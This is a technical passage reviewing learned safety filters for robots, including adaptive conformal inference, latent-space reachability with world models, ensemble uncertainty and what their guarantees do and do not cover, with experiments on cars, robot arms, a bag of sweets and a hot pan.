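For α = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and T = 100, this is 0.85/5 = 0.17, so up to 37% of the bounds could fail. After 1,000 steps, the difference is at most 0.017. The limit on excess misses is tighter. Summing the updates shows that the excess equals (α − α_{T+1})/(Tλ), and α_{T+1} cannot fall below −λ, because a negative α_t makes the margin infinite and rules out a miss. The excess after 100 steps is therefore at most 0.05. These limits hold for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chooses. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the ordinary one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data.

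*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the update to a safety filter called ACoFi. After each action, the filter observes the next state and computes a target value from the right-hand side of the discounted equation. It records how far the network's earlier value for the action exceeded this target. The margin for the next decision is a quantile of all past overestimates, with the quantile level set by the current α_t. After too many misses, the margin becomes infinite and the fallback policy takes over.

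The target contains the network's own value for the next state, so the method checks whether successive predictions agree, not whether the system is safe. If V is too high by a similar amount at both steps, the errors largely cancel and the margin hardly grows. ACoFi therefore offers little protection when the learned model behind V is itself wrong. Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, nominal actions lead to states with a learned value below a chosen positive threshold in at most a fraction α of steps. They call this a soft safety guarantee, and they do not assume the fallback policy is safe.

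Two simulations with image observations compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold. In the first, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The value function was trained at constant speed, then tested with random disturbances to the speed, the steering or both. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. A step counts as unsafe if the learned value is at or below 0.1.

| Disturbance | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Fallback steps, fixed threshold | Fallback steps, ACoFi |
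|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The second simulation had fixed and movable obstacles, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. The learned value was negative in 140 steps per run with the fixed threshold and in 20 to 54 with ACoFi, depending on α. Both filters reduced performance, from 5.9 goals per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi. Both tests use the learned value to define an unsafe step, so these results show that ACoFi keeps the network's own estimate higher, but they are only indirect evidence about collisions.

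### Why an average over time permits a fatal error

A car that crashes once in 1,000 steps may have missed only one bound, a miss rate of 0.1%. Because that is far below a target of 20%, adaptive inference would reduce the margin. The average guarantee works because later steps make up for earlier misses, but a fatal crash ends the run before they can.

The update rule can also shrink the filter's margin just before a larger one is needed. With the settings above, if 50 bounds in a row hold on a clear road, α_t rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and the margin shrinks to the 30th percentile of past errors. If conditions then change suddenly, α_t falls back below 0.2 only after 13 consecutive misses.

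Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, use a related rule that adjusts the margin itself, and prove a bound on the share of misses in every window of W consecutive steps. With a step size of a tenth of the largest possible error, the bound is α + 11/W. For α = 0.1, this exceeds 1 in windows of 12 steps or fewer, so the guarantee allows every step in such a window to be a miss. The guarantee for the whole controller also assumes that the system becomes predictable enough if it stays cautious for long enough.

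In their highway simulation, a car drove among 50 others, and each run ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision. The training data covered speeds of 20 to 30 m/s. When the team raised the top speed to 50 m/s, runs with a policy trained for speed lasted 13.3 seconds on average. They also tested a filter that switched to a safer policy when the predicted distance to other cars, corrected by the adaptive margin, became too small. The filter raised the average to 34.9 seconds, but some runs still ended in a collision, since the average was below 40 seconds.

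Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call the underlying problem severity-blindness: the standard update responds in the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They give each step a cost c_t between 0 and 1, which is positive only if the system violates a constraint, and change the rule to

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ (α − err_t (1 + b c_t))

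where b sets how strongly the filter reacts to severe violations. If some action always satisfies the corrected constraint, the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most α, and the average cost is at most α/b. On a standard control problem in which a weak car has to climb a hill, with α = 0.1, the share of violations fell from 6.0% with the standard rule to 1.5%, and the average cost fell by almost four fifths. In another test, the standard rule allowed ten violations after the dynamics changed, while the new rule recovered after one. A larger b lowers the permitted average cost, but a single violation of the highest severity in 10,000 steps adds only 0.0001 to that average.

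## A robot handling an open bag: reachability inside a learned world model

The designers of the highway filter had a simulator for the car's motion and could measure its distance to danger. But when a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets, nobody can write down how the sweets will slide as the soft bag folds, or define a spill as a set of coordinates. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter for this task by learning the dynamics, the failure set and the value function from recorded trials. They call it a latent safety filter because it applies reachability analysis to a world model's latent states, the lists of numbers into which an encoder compresses camera images.

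### From recorded trials to a filter

The filter had to keep Skittles, which are small round sweets, from falling out of the bag. The team built it in five steps.

1. Collect data. Two cameras recorded 1,300 runs at 15 images per second. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them. Another 150 were demonstrations of picking up the bag safely, and the last 150 were demonstrations that spilled sweets on the table.
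2. Train the world model. The encoder is DINOv2, an existing image network that the team left unchanged. It divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers, so one camera view becomes 98,304 numbers. A second network learns to predict the next description from the last three, the arm's position and its actions.
3. Train a failure classifier to serve as the margin function. The lead author marked the frame in which each spill began, which took about 2.5 hours for all the runs. Every frame from then on counts as a failure, and every earlier one as safe.
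4. Learn the value function and the fallback policy in imagined rollouts, which exist only as predictions of the world model. Each one starts from a recorded image, because an arbitrary list of numbers might not match any real scene. Reinforcement learning trains one network to estimate the value and another to choose the action that maximizes it. The robot spills nothing in this step, and nobody has to demonstrate a recovery.
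5. Filter the actions. Fifteen times a second, the world model predicts the latent state that the nominal action would lead to. If its value is above 0.3, the arm carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. The exact theory would put the threshold at zero, but the team raised it to allow for errors and delays.

The classifier assigns each latent state z a score l(z). Training minimizes the sum of two averages:

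average over safe images of max{0, δ − l(z)} + average over failure images of max{0, δ + l(z)}

The penalty disappears once every safe image scores at least δ and every failure image scores at most −δ. Without a positive δ, the classifier could avoid all penalties by scoring every image zero. The labels don't record how close the bag is to spilling, so a bag that the arm has just jerked upwards counts as safe until sweets visibly fall out. The value function has to provide any earlier warning.

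Nakamura and colleagues trained the value function on the discounted safety equation with γ = 0.9999. If the margin is 1 before a spill and −1 after it, discounting makes a state with an unavoidable spill look safe only when the spill is more than about 6,900 steps away. That is nearly eight minutes at 15 steps per second, so discounting matters little here. The learned parts are a bigger problem because each replaces something the exact proof takes as given.

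| The exact proof assumes | The bag filter uses | Example of a dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| An observed state | Numbers computed from camera images | Sweets slide towards the opening, out of view |
| Correct dynamics with bounded disturbances | A network's prediction of the next latent state | The real bag tips further than the predicted one |
| A correct failure set | A classifier trained on hand-labelled images | An unfamiliar kind of spill scores as safe |
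| An exact value function | A network trained on imagined rollouts | The value is still positive when a spill is unavoidable |
| The best safe action | A second network, trained with the first | A safe action exists, but the network chooses another |
| The system that the engineer modelled | Data from one kind of bag | The robot meets a stiffer bag |

The team has no bound on any of these errors, which can compound. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that errors in the world model can carry over into the value function, which learns from the model's predictions. Missing information can be just as harmful. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot whose filter used ordinary color images but no infrared camera failed to lift a hot pan in 85% of trials.

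The latent equation also has no adversary. When a world model predicts several possible next states with different probabilities, the equation uses their average value. If an action leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.8, so the filter would allow it despite a one-in-ten chance of failure. Nakamura and colleagues note that the equation could instead use the worst of several sampled outcomes. The bag's world model predicts only one next state, so its equation doesn't account for any other outcome.

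### What its designers claim

If the networks solved the undiscounted equation exactly, the step-by-step argument for the exact filter would apply inside a world model that makes a single prediction at each step. The predicted latent state would then never enter the region that the classifier labels as failure. This guarantee would cover only the model's predictions about the bag. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) states that a certificate on the latent state does not automatically certify the true system.

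Nakamura and colleagues write that even an optimal solution would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The robot would do its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". They claim no formal assurance for the filter they built, because the world model, the classifier and the value function may all be wrong, and they leave how these errors combine to future work. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) similarly describes such filters as empirical safeguards without strict analytic guarantees, so the case for them rests on experiments.

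### A simulated car with a known answer

The first experiment used a problem small enough to solve on a grid. A car drives at 1 m/s and can go straight or turn left or right at a fixed rate. It must avoid a round obstacle with a 0.5 m radius. The latent filter received only the car's heading and an image of the scene. It learned from 2,000 runs of random driving, with failure labels from the simulator. For comparison, the team trained a second filter with the same reinforcement-learning method but gave it the true state, dynamics and margin.

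| | Filter with the true state | Latent filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classified as safe (share of all states) | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe (share of all states) | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Safe starting states from which the fallback policy avoided the obstacle | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The latent filter was wrong slightly more often overall, but more of its errors were cautious. Its fallback policy was weaker. It hit the obstacle from 4% of starting states from which the exact controller would have stayed safe, and even a correct value would not have prevented those crashes. The conditions were also favorable, because random driving covered the whole scene and the simulator supplied accurate labels.

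The team then trained a world model on runs in which the car never turned right. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. This error is cautious because the missing data concerned a way to escape. Missing data about failures would instead lead the filter to classify unsafe states as safe. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict. The model's training data therefore needs to include some failures.

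### Blocks that the robot may touch but not topple

In the second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one unsafe run, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, once the red blocks had fallen. The value function had turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

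The nominal policy had learned the task with a penalty for knocking over red blocks. The team compared the latent filter with SQRL, which uses the same world model and classifier but estimates the risk of a violation and intervenes when that risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Each method ran from 50 random starting positions.

| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
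| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced failures from 18 runs to 10 without stopping the robot from finishing the task. With only 50 runs per method, some of that difference could be luck. A fifth of the runs with the filter still failed.

### Trials with a real bag

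On the real robot, a person first controlled the arm remotely. Without the filter, lifting the bag sharply by its closed end spilled the sweets. With the filter on, the fallback policy overrode the lift and the sweets stayed inside. The filter slowed the arm when the person moved the bag from side to side, but didn't intervene when they lifted it by the open end. The paper gives no failure rates for these trials.

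The team then used the same filter with two policies, each trained on 100 human demonstrations. The weak policy learned to lift the bag by its closed end. In its demonstrations, the team had sealed the opening from the inside so that nothing could fall out. The strong policy learned a safe grasp from the middle. Each policy made 15 successful grasps with the filter and 15 without.

The weak policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. The spills were also much smaller with the filter. Three of the four involved a single sweet and the fourth lost 24% of the bag's contents, whereas the robot often lost about 85% without the filter. The strong policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs, both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

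These samples are too small to support a useful certificate. The weak policy with the filter failed in four of 15 independent runs. The counting method that Lin and Bansal used for the three cars then gives 95% confidence only that this policy spills in fewer than about 51% of runs.

Finally, the team replayed a recorded unsafe lift with bags and backgrounds that were not in the training images, which showed red Skittles bags on a wooden table. The filter also prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth over the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. With one kind, the fallback policy took over before the spill but too late to prevent it.

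Nakamura and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 produces similar descriptions for bags that differ only in color, so the learned dynamics still apply. A stiffer bag moves differently, and the world model had no data to learn this from. The tests are too few to establish this explanation, but they show that success with a new appearance is little evidence of success with new dynamics.

### Smoother interventions

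A least-restrictive filter can keep the sweets in the bag by refusing to lift it. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replaced the switch with a smaller correction. Let Q(z, a) be the learned value of taking action a in latent state z, and a* the fallback action. The filter looks for the action closest to the nominal one that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α (Q(z, a*) − ε)

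where ε is a small allowance for error and α is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0 and α = 0.85, if the fallback action has a value of 0.4, the filter allows any action with a value of at least 0.34.

This rule works poorly with an ordinary failure classifier. Almost every safe image gets a score near the maximum, so all actions look equally safe until just before a failure. The team therefore added a training penalty that makes the score change gradually between safe and failed images. They also trained the value function on actions from both the nominal and fallback policies, since the filter has to compare the two.

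Their theorem concerns smoothness. If the margin function has Lipschitz constant L_l and the dynamics have L_f, the discounted value function's constant is at most

L_l × max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γ L_f) }

provided that γ L_f is below 1. With γ = 0.995, as on their robot, the same action could move two nearby states apart by at most about 0.5% per step. The team acknowledges that contact between objects can make L_f large and that the assumptions may not hold in a latent space. Even where the theorem applies, a smooth value function can still be too high.

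They tested the filter on the Skittles task with a nominal policy that had learned both safe and unsafe grasps. Each method ran 20 times from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Least-restrictive | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, smooth classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

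The smooth version more than doubled the success rate, which is a gain in capability, but the team states that the learned components rule out formal safety guarantees. Training on the nominal policy's actions also ties the filter to that policy.

### Other encoders and constraints chosen at run time

In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five existing image networks as encoders. In one simulated task, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. Without a filter, the robot averaged 4.98 violations per run. The best filter, whose encoder the team had trained further on the safety task, reduced this to 0.42, but another filter raised it to 8.14. The best filter's encoder had produced the weakest of the fine-tuned failure classifiers, with a correlation of only 0.45 with the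 true labels. A filter has to anticipate failures as well as recognize them, so testing the classifier alone is a poor way to predict how well the filter will work. The comparison helps engineers choose an encoder but adds no safety guarantee.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify the failure set at run time with an image of an unwanted outcome, such as sweets in a forbidden part of a table. A network measures how similar the current latent state is to that image, and conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold. If the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, the threshold catches a true match with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee does not cover the value function, to which the team applies the same threshold, assuming its errors are small. In their car simulation, α was 0.005, yet the fallback policy failed from 7.6% of safe starting states.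 The method also assumes that the constraint image resembles images in the world model's training data.

Users could specify a wider range of constraints in language. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter to follow instructions such as "avoid the milk box". In 50 simulated scenes where a robot had to move a block, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of runs, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. The collision rate was also 46% when the filter received the objects' true positions instead of images, so better vision alone might not help. In a separate test, the filter let the robot hit the named object in 26% of runs, and in 52% when the object was new to the filter. In *CrossSafe* (2026), the same team trained one filter for several simulated robots and reduced collisions on a robot left out of training.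 The team claims no guarantee for either filter.

A filter that accepts any instruction also needs a classifier that can recognize any failure. In the language study, the team tested eleven models that process images and text on 500 images, half of which showed failures. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the failures. Five models detected fewer than 10%. The model that detected the most failures caught 85.6% of them but also raised false alarms on 64.4% of the safe images. The team therefore trained its filter on exact distances from the simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

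## A car on a slippery patch: world models that are wrong while appearing certain

Cao and Bansal, in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on images from 1,500 runs of a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. They added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, and tested three existing safety filters there. One was Nakamura and colleagues' latent filter, which doesn't check whether its world model is right. The other two, UNISafe and ACoFi, each monitor a signal that should rise when the model becomes unreliable. The car crashed with all three filters, and neither signal rose noticeably when the car entered the patch.

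### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, designed UNISafe to handle gaps in the training data. In one of their examples, a car had to avoid two regions, but the world model had no training data from inside one of them. When a predicted rollout took the car into that region, the next predicted image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such rollouts would learn that driving into the region is harmless.

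UNISafe looks for unreliable predictions by comparing several networks:

1. Train a group of small networks, called an ensemble, to predict the next latent state from the present one and the action. The team used ten for the car and five for a robot arm. They start from different random weights but learn from the same data, and each outputs a mean and a variance.
2. Measure how much their predictions disagree. Call this number u.
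3. Use held-out runs to set a threshold ε, above which a prediction counts as unfamiliar.
4. Replace the margin l(z) with min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }, where κ is a positive constant, and train the value function and fallback policy as before.

The new margin is negative whenever u exceeds ε, so the failure set now includes unfamiliar predictions. The fallback policy then learns to avoid both states that lead to a known failure and states from which the robot would inevitably end up in an unfamiliar situation.

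The disagreement is a difference between two entropies, which measure how spread out a distribution is:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose there are two networks predicting a single number, both with standard deviation σ, and their means are m apart. With the type of entropy that Seo and colleagues use, this works out as

u = −ln( (1 + exp(−m²/(4σ²))) / 2 )

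The value of u is 0 when the means coincide, 0.38 when they are two standard deviations apart, and never more than 0.69. Dividing m by σ means that the same gap produces a smaller u when both networks predict a noisy outcome. This is deliberate, because a block that slides a little differently each time is unpredictable even though the networks may have been trained on many examples of it sliding.

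To set ε, UNISafe finds the level of disagreement that only 5% of the steps in each held-out run exceed. It then chooses ε so that only about 5% of the runs have a higher level. If a new run is exchangeable with the held-out ones, there is a 95% probability that UNISafe flags at most 5% of its steps. This limits false alarms on familiar runs. It doesn't limit how many wrong predictions go undetected, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar cases.

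UNISafe worked well when the problem was missing data. In one test, a car had to avoid a round obstacle using a world model trained on 1,000 runs that stayed out of the unsafe set and only 50 random ones. The ordinary latent filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 safe starting states in which the car faced the obstacle, the fallback policy avoided a collision 63% of the time with the ordinary filter and 82% with UNISafe. With 500 random runs in the training data, the two filters were equally accurate.

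The team also tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The tests used two nominal policies, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other by imitating successful runs.

| Nominal policy | Filter | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 41% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Ordinary latent filter | 30% | 1% |
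| Reinforcement learning | UNISafe | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation | None | 44% | 4% |
| Imitation | Ordinary latent filter | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 15% | 28% |

A real-robot experiment replayed the actions from 50 runs in which a Jenga tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 82% of replays with the ordinary latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

Seo and colleagues' conformal bound covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, and they don't claim a guarantee for the whole filter. They acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the transition is familiar.

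### Why the ensemble agreed

The slippery patch is an example of that last problem. The networks in the ensemble receive the latent state and the action, and nothing about the car's position, heading or steering was unusual. They had all learned from runs at ordinary speed, so they predicted ordinary movement. If each network predicts that the car will move 5 cm but it moves 7.5 cm, u is still zero, because the formula compares the predictions only with one another. Adding more networks trained on the same data would not help.

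Cao and Bansal mapped the networks' disagreement over the car's positions and headings and found that it was not noticeably different inside the patch than outside. During the test run, the disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The training data covered this region, but the dynamics had changed. In UNISafe's own car tests, by contrast, the training data left out whole regions, so the networks had no shared data there to make them agree.

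ACoFi failed because its score measures only whether the value network's successive estimates agree. The car entered the patch at step 10, and for several steps afterwards the score was exactly zero. The network's values indicated that the car was getting safer as it sped towards the obstacle, so the margin did not change.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

On the patch, the first prediction was already wrong. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement can also be misleading over longer rollouts, even when it is informative at the start. The paper studied the recurrent state-space model, the type of world model used in both UNISafe and the slippery-patch experiment.

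The team trained models on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, and repeated the training five times per task. They then picked the ten starting states on which an ensemble of five networks disagreed least and the ten on which it disagreed most. From each state, the model predicted 50 steps ahead without new images. The team ran the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the true ones.

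When the model started from familiar states, disagreement stayed low while the position error grew. When it started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the same low level, even though the predictions were still getting worse. This happened because the model received no new images. When it received one at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar states and improved from unfamiliar ones.

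Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which predicted states are pulled towards parts of the latent space with plenty of training data. The ensemble's predictions agree there, even if the real system is in a different state. When they plotted the rollouts in two dimensions, the unfamiliar ones joined the main flow of familiar transitions. In a model that used joint angles and speeds instead of images, an unfamiliar rollout became unstable and the ensemble's disagreement stayed high, which is a much more useful warning. They treat the plots as observations, not definitive evidence, and have no formal account of the mechanism.

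The predicted rollouts also overestimated rewards, probably because the trained policy performed well in the familiar regions. A latent safety filter learns its value function from the same kind of rollout, up to 30 steps long in UNISafe's arm experiments. If most of the training data are safe, rollouts that drift towards them would make dangerous actions look safe. Berger and colleagues didn't measure safety values, so this is an inference, but it is consistent with UNISafe's example, in which the car jumped out of the forbidden region.

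Other studies show that disagreement can be informative in some models and nearly useless in others. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five trained versions of a model with a different architecture. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task and 0.03 when they were random. The predictions again moved towards the training data, but the results did not meet the test Vakalis had set in advance for an attractor effect.

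*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) gives more favorable evidence from a robot dynamics model, where disagreement and error had a correlation of at least 0.58 among predictions made equally far ahead. But *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports that, in a driving simulator, disagreement was no better than chance at flagging obstacles that had disappeared from the world model's predictions. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right, even though high disagreement is often a good reason for caution.

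### Comparing the prediction with what happened

Cao and Bansal propose a filter that measures the world model's error directly. Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor did something similar when it compared predicted and measured accelerations in flight. The new filter makes the comparison between latent states:

1. Encode the latest image, and calculate the distance e between the resulting latent state and the one the world model had predicted.
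2. Add e to the list of past errors and use adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius q, which grows after errors that exceed it and shrinks after errors that don't.
3. Predict the latent state that the nominal action would lead to. Search all the latent states within the radius of this prediction for the one with the lowest value.
4. Compare that lowest value, instead of the predicted state's own value, with the filter's threshold.

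Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4, the value falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the threshold is 0.15. The lowest value within a radius of 0.5 is 0.3, so the filter allows the action. If recent errors have increased the radius to 2, the lowest value is 0, so the fallback policy takes over. The value network doesn't change, so the filter needs no retraining.

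The radius also has an upper limit, q_max, which comes from the errors in calibration runs. Without this limit, the search could reach latent states that don't correspond to any real scene. The filter uses the full q_max at the start of a run, when it has few errors from which to set the radius.

The error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery patch. The radius grew, the lowest value fell, and the fallback policy steered the car around the obstacle.

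This filter reacts only after an error has happened, so if the patch began right in front of the obstacle, the first large error might come too late. The search can also miss the lowest point because it follows the value network's gradient.

Distance in latent space is also a poor measure of physical difference. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) trained safety filters against the worst next state in a calibrated set, and compared several ways of defining the set. They tested the filters on two simulated cars for which they could calculate the right answer. For a car whose steering sometimes reversed, a set based on plain distance led the filter to classify 79% of safe states as unsafe. For a car that random disturbances pushed sideways and forwards, the same type of set led the filter to classify 25% of unsafe states as safe.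 These filters used the set during training, so the results are only indirect evidence about Cao and Bansal's search. They do show that a ball based on plain distance can be too large for one kind of error and too small for another.

Seo and Bajcsy got much better results by measuring how far the predicted probability distribution had shifted and excluding unfamiliar latent states. The rates of both kinds of misclassification were then between 2% and 7% for both cars. On a real robot that had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, their filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%. However, they fix the size of the set before deployment, so it doesn't grow if the robot later encounters dynamics that the calibration runs didn't include.

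### A vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal next compared the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 runs, 1,286 of them failures. Some tests included only the errors the model already made. In others, they created a mismatch by doubling or halving the model's time step, or by giving it images up to four steps old.

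Without an added mismatch, the new filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. With a mismatch, it had the most successes and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the ordinary latent filter. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate with a mismatch, but many of its runs stalled. The members of its ensemble often disagreed in this more complicated task, so UNISafe kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and calling the fallback policy, which could not get the arm back to familiar states.

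The new filter also left more runs unfinished when there was a mismatch. After an intervention, the nominal policy has to continue from wherever the fallback policy left the arm, which it wasn't trained to do. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished run is better than a broken vase, since the robot can try again. That is reasonable for this task, but which filter ranks higher depends on how serious a stalled robot is.

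In the hardware experiment, a robot used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a run failed if the tomato landed outside. The team recorded 20 failed and 20 successful runs in each of three conditions, then replayed the actions with each of the four filters, for 480 replays in total. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it left intact.

- In ordinary conditions, all four filters prevented a significant number of failures.
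- When the robot jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and the ordinary latent filter prevented few failures. The new filter and UNISafe prevented many, since the sudden movement was unfamiliar enough for the ensemble to disagree.
- When the images were ten steps old, or two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. Old images still look familiar, which probably explains why UNISafe's disagreement stayed low.

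Replaying recorded actions favors UNISafe, because the recording continues whatever the filter does, so the robot cannot stall as it did in simulation. The samples are also small. Even if a filter prevented all 20 failures in one condition, its true failure rate there could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

The search more than doubled the computing time, to about 40 milliseconds per step. The robot acts every 67 milliseconds, so this was fast enough.

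### What the theorem bounds

Cao and Bansal prove a theorem about their filter, but it concerns prediction errors and not failures. Over a run of T steps, with probability at least 1 − α_cal,

share of steps with e > min{q, q_max} ≤ α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

Here α is the target miss rate of adaptive conformal inference, and λ is its step size. The other two levels, α_traj and α_cal, determine q_max. For each calibration run, the team finds the error that a share α_traj of the steps exceed. They then choose q_max so that this error is greater than q_max in a share α_cal of the runs.

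An error that exceeds the smaller of q and q_max must exceed at least one of them, so the proof adds the bounds on how often each happens. Adaptive conformal inference limits how often the error exceeds q, which gives the first and last terms. The calibration runs limit how often it exceeds q_max, which gives the middle term and the probability.

On the real robot, α was 0.2, λ was 0.05, and α_traj and α_cal were both 0.25. For a run of 100 steps, or about seven seconds, the last term is 0.17, as in the earlier example with the same settings, and the bound is

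0.2 + 0.25 + 0.17 = 0.62

So with probability at least 75%, the error exceeds the radius in at most 62% of steps. In the remaining runs, up to a quarter of the total, the error could exceed it at every step. Longer runs lower the bound, but never below 45%. Using the tighter limit on excess misses from adaptive conformal inference would reduce the 62% to 50%. With the stricter settings in the arm simulation, the bound is 47% for 100 steps and holds with probability 95%.

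None of these figures is a failure rate. An error larger than the radius may be harmless, for example if the tomato rolls towards the back of the pan instead of the front. The robot can fail even when every error is within the radius, because the value network's estimates may be too high throughout the ball, or the fallback policy may drop the tomato. Since the bound applies to the whole run, all the errors larger than the radius could occur in the second when the robot throws without violating it.

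The theorem also assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, and a slippery patch violates this assumption. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need it, but its guarantee applies to q, not to the capped radius. If a patch makes every error larger than q_max, every step is a miss, however much q grows. Removing the cap would restore a bound of 37% for 100 steps under any conditions, but the search would then include latent states that match no real scene, and the filter might hardly let the robot move.

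Cao and Bansal point out that the filter itself can break exchangeability if it makes recovery movements absent from the calibration runs. They state that their method is reactive and "does not provide formal safety guarantees".

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) aim for a stronger result by planning ahead. Their controller puts a conformal bound on the latent prediction error at each future step and calculates how far these errors could move the robot from its plan. It accepts a plan only if a calibrated classifier classifies every latent state within that range as safe. The resulting probability applies to the whole plan, so the risk allowed at each step must be small. A 5% risk over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 calibration cases. But the errors in operation must be exchangeable with the calibration errors, so the guarantee wouldn't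 cover a car that encountered its first slippery patch after calibration.

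## What the encoder leaves out: safe and unsafe states that look the same

Cao and Bansal's filter detects a wrong world model by comparing each prediction with the next image. The comparison can reveal an error only if the image shows it and the encoder keeps that information. A color camera doesn't show how hot a pan is, so the pan could overheat while every prediction about the next image was correct.

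### A pan whose temperature the camera cannot see

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A run failed if the wax got hotter than 72°C. The nominal policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the safety filter had to lift it in time. The team recorded 180 runs in which a person raised and lowered the pan, and used an infrared camera to label the failures. They then trained three world models, each with its own latent safety filter.

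| Images the encoder receives | Images the network learns to reconstruct | Trials in which the filter lifted the pan |
|---|---|---|
| Color | Color | 3 of 20 |
| Color and infrared | Color and infrared | 20 of 20 |
| Color | Color and infrared | 20 of 20 |

The color-only filter often intervened early enough, but its fallback policy had not learned to lift the pan. Its world model predicted that lifting would lead to overheating, so the value function penalized the one action that would have helped. On held-out runs, the color-only model wrongly predicted a failure in 15% of 16-step sequences, compared with 0.4% for the model that received infrared images.

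A simulated version shows how such a policy can arise. A car could warm up on a hot disc but had to leave before it overheated. The color images showed burns only after the car had left. The filter that used only color images learned to stop the car on the disc, where it overheated but no image showed a burn. With infrared images, the filter accelerated the car off the disc.

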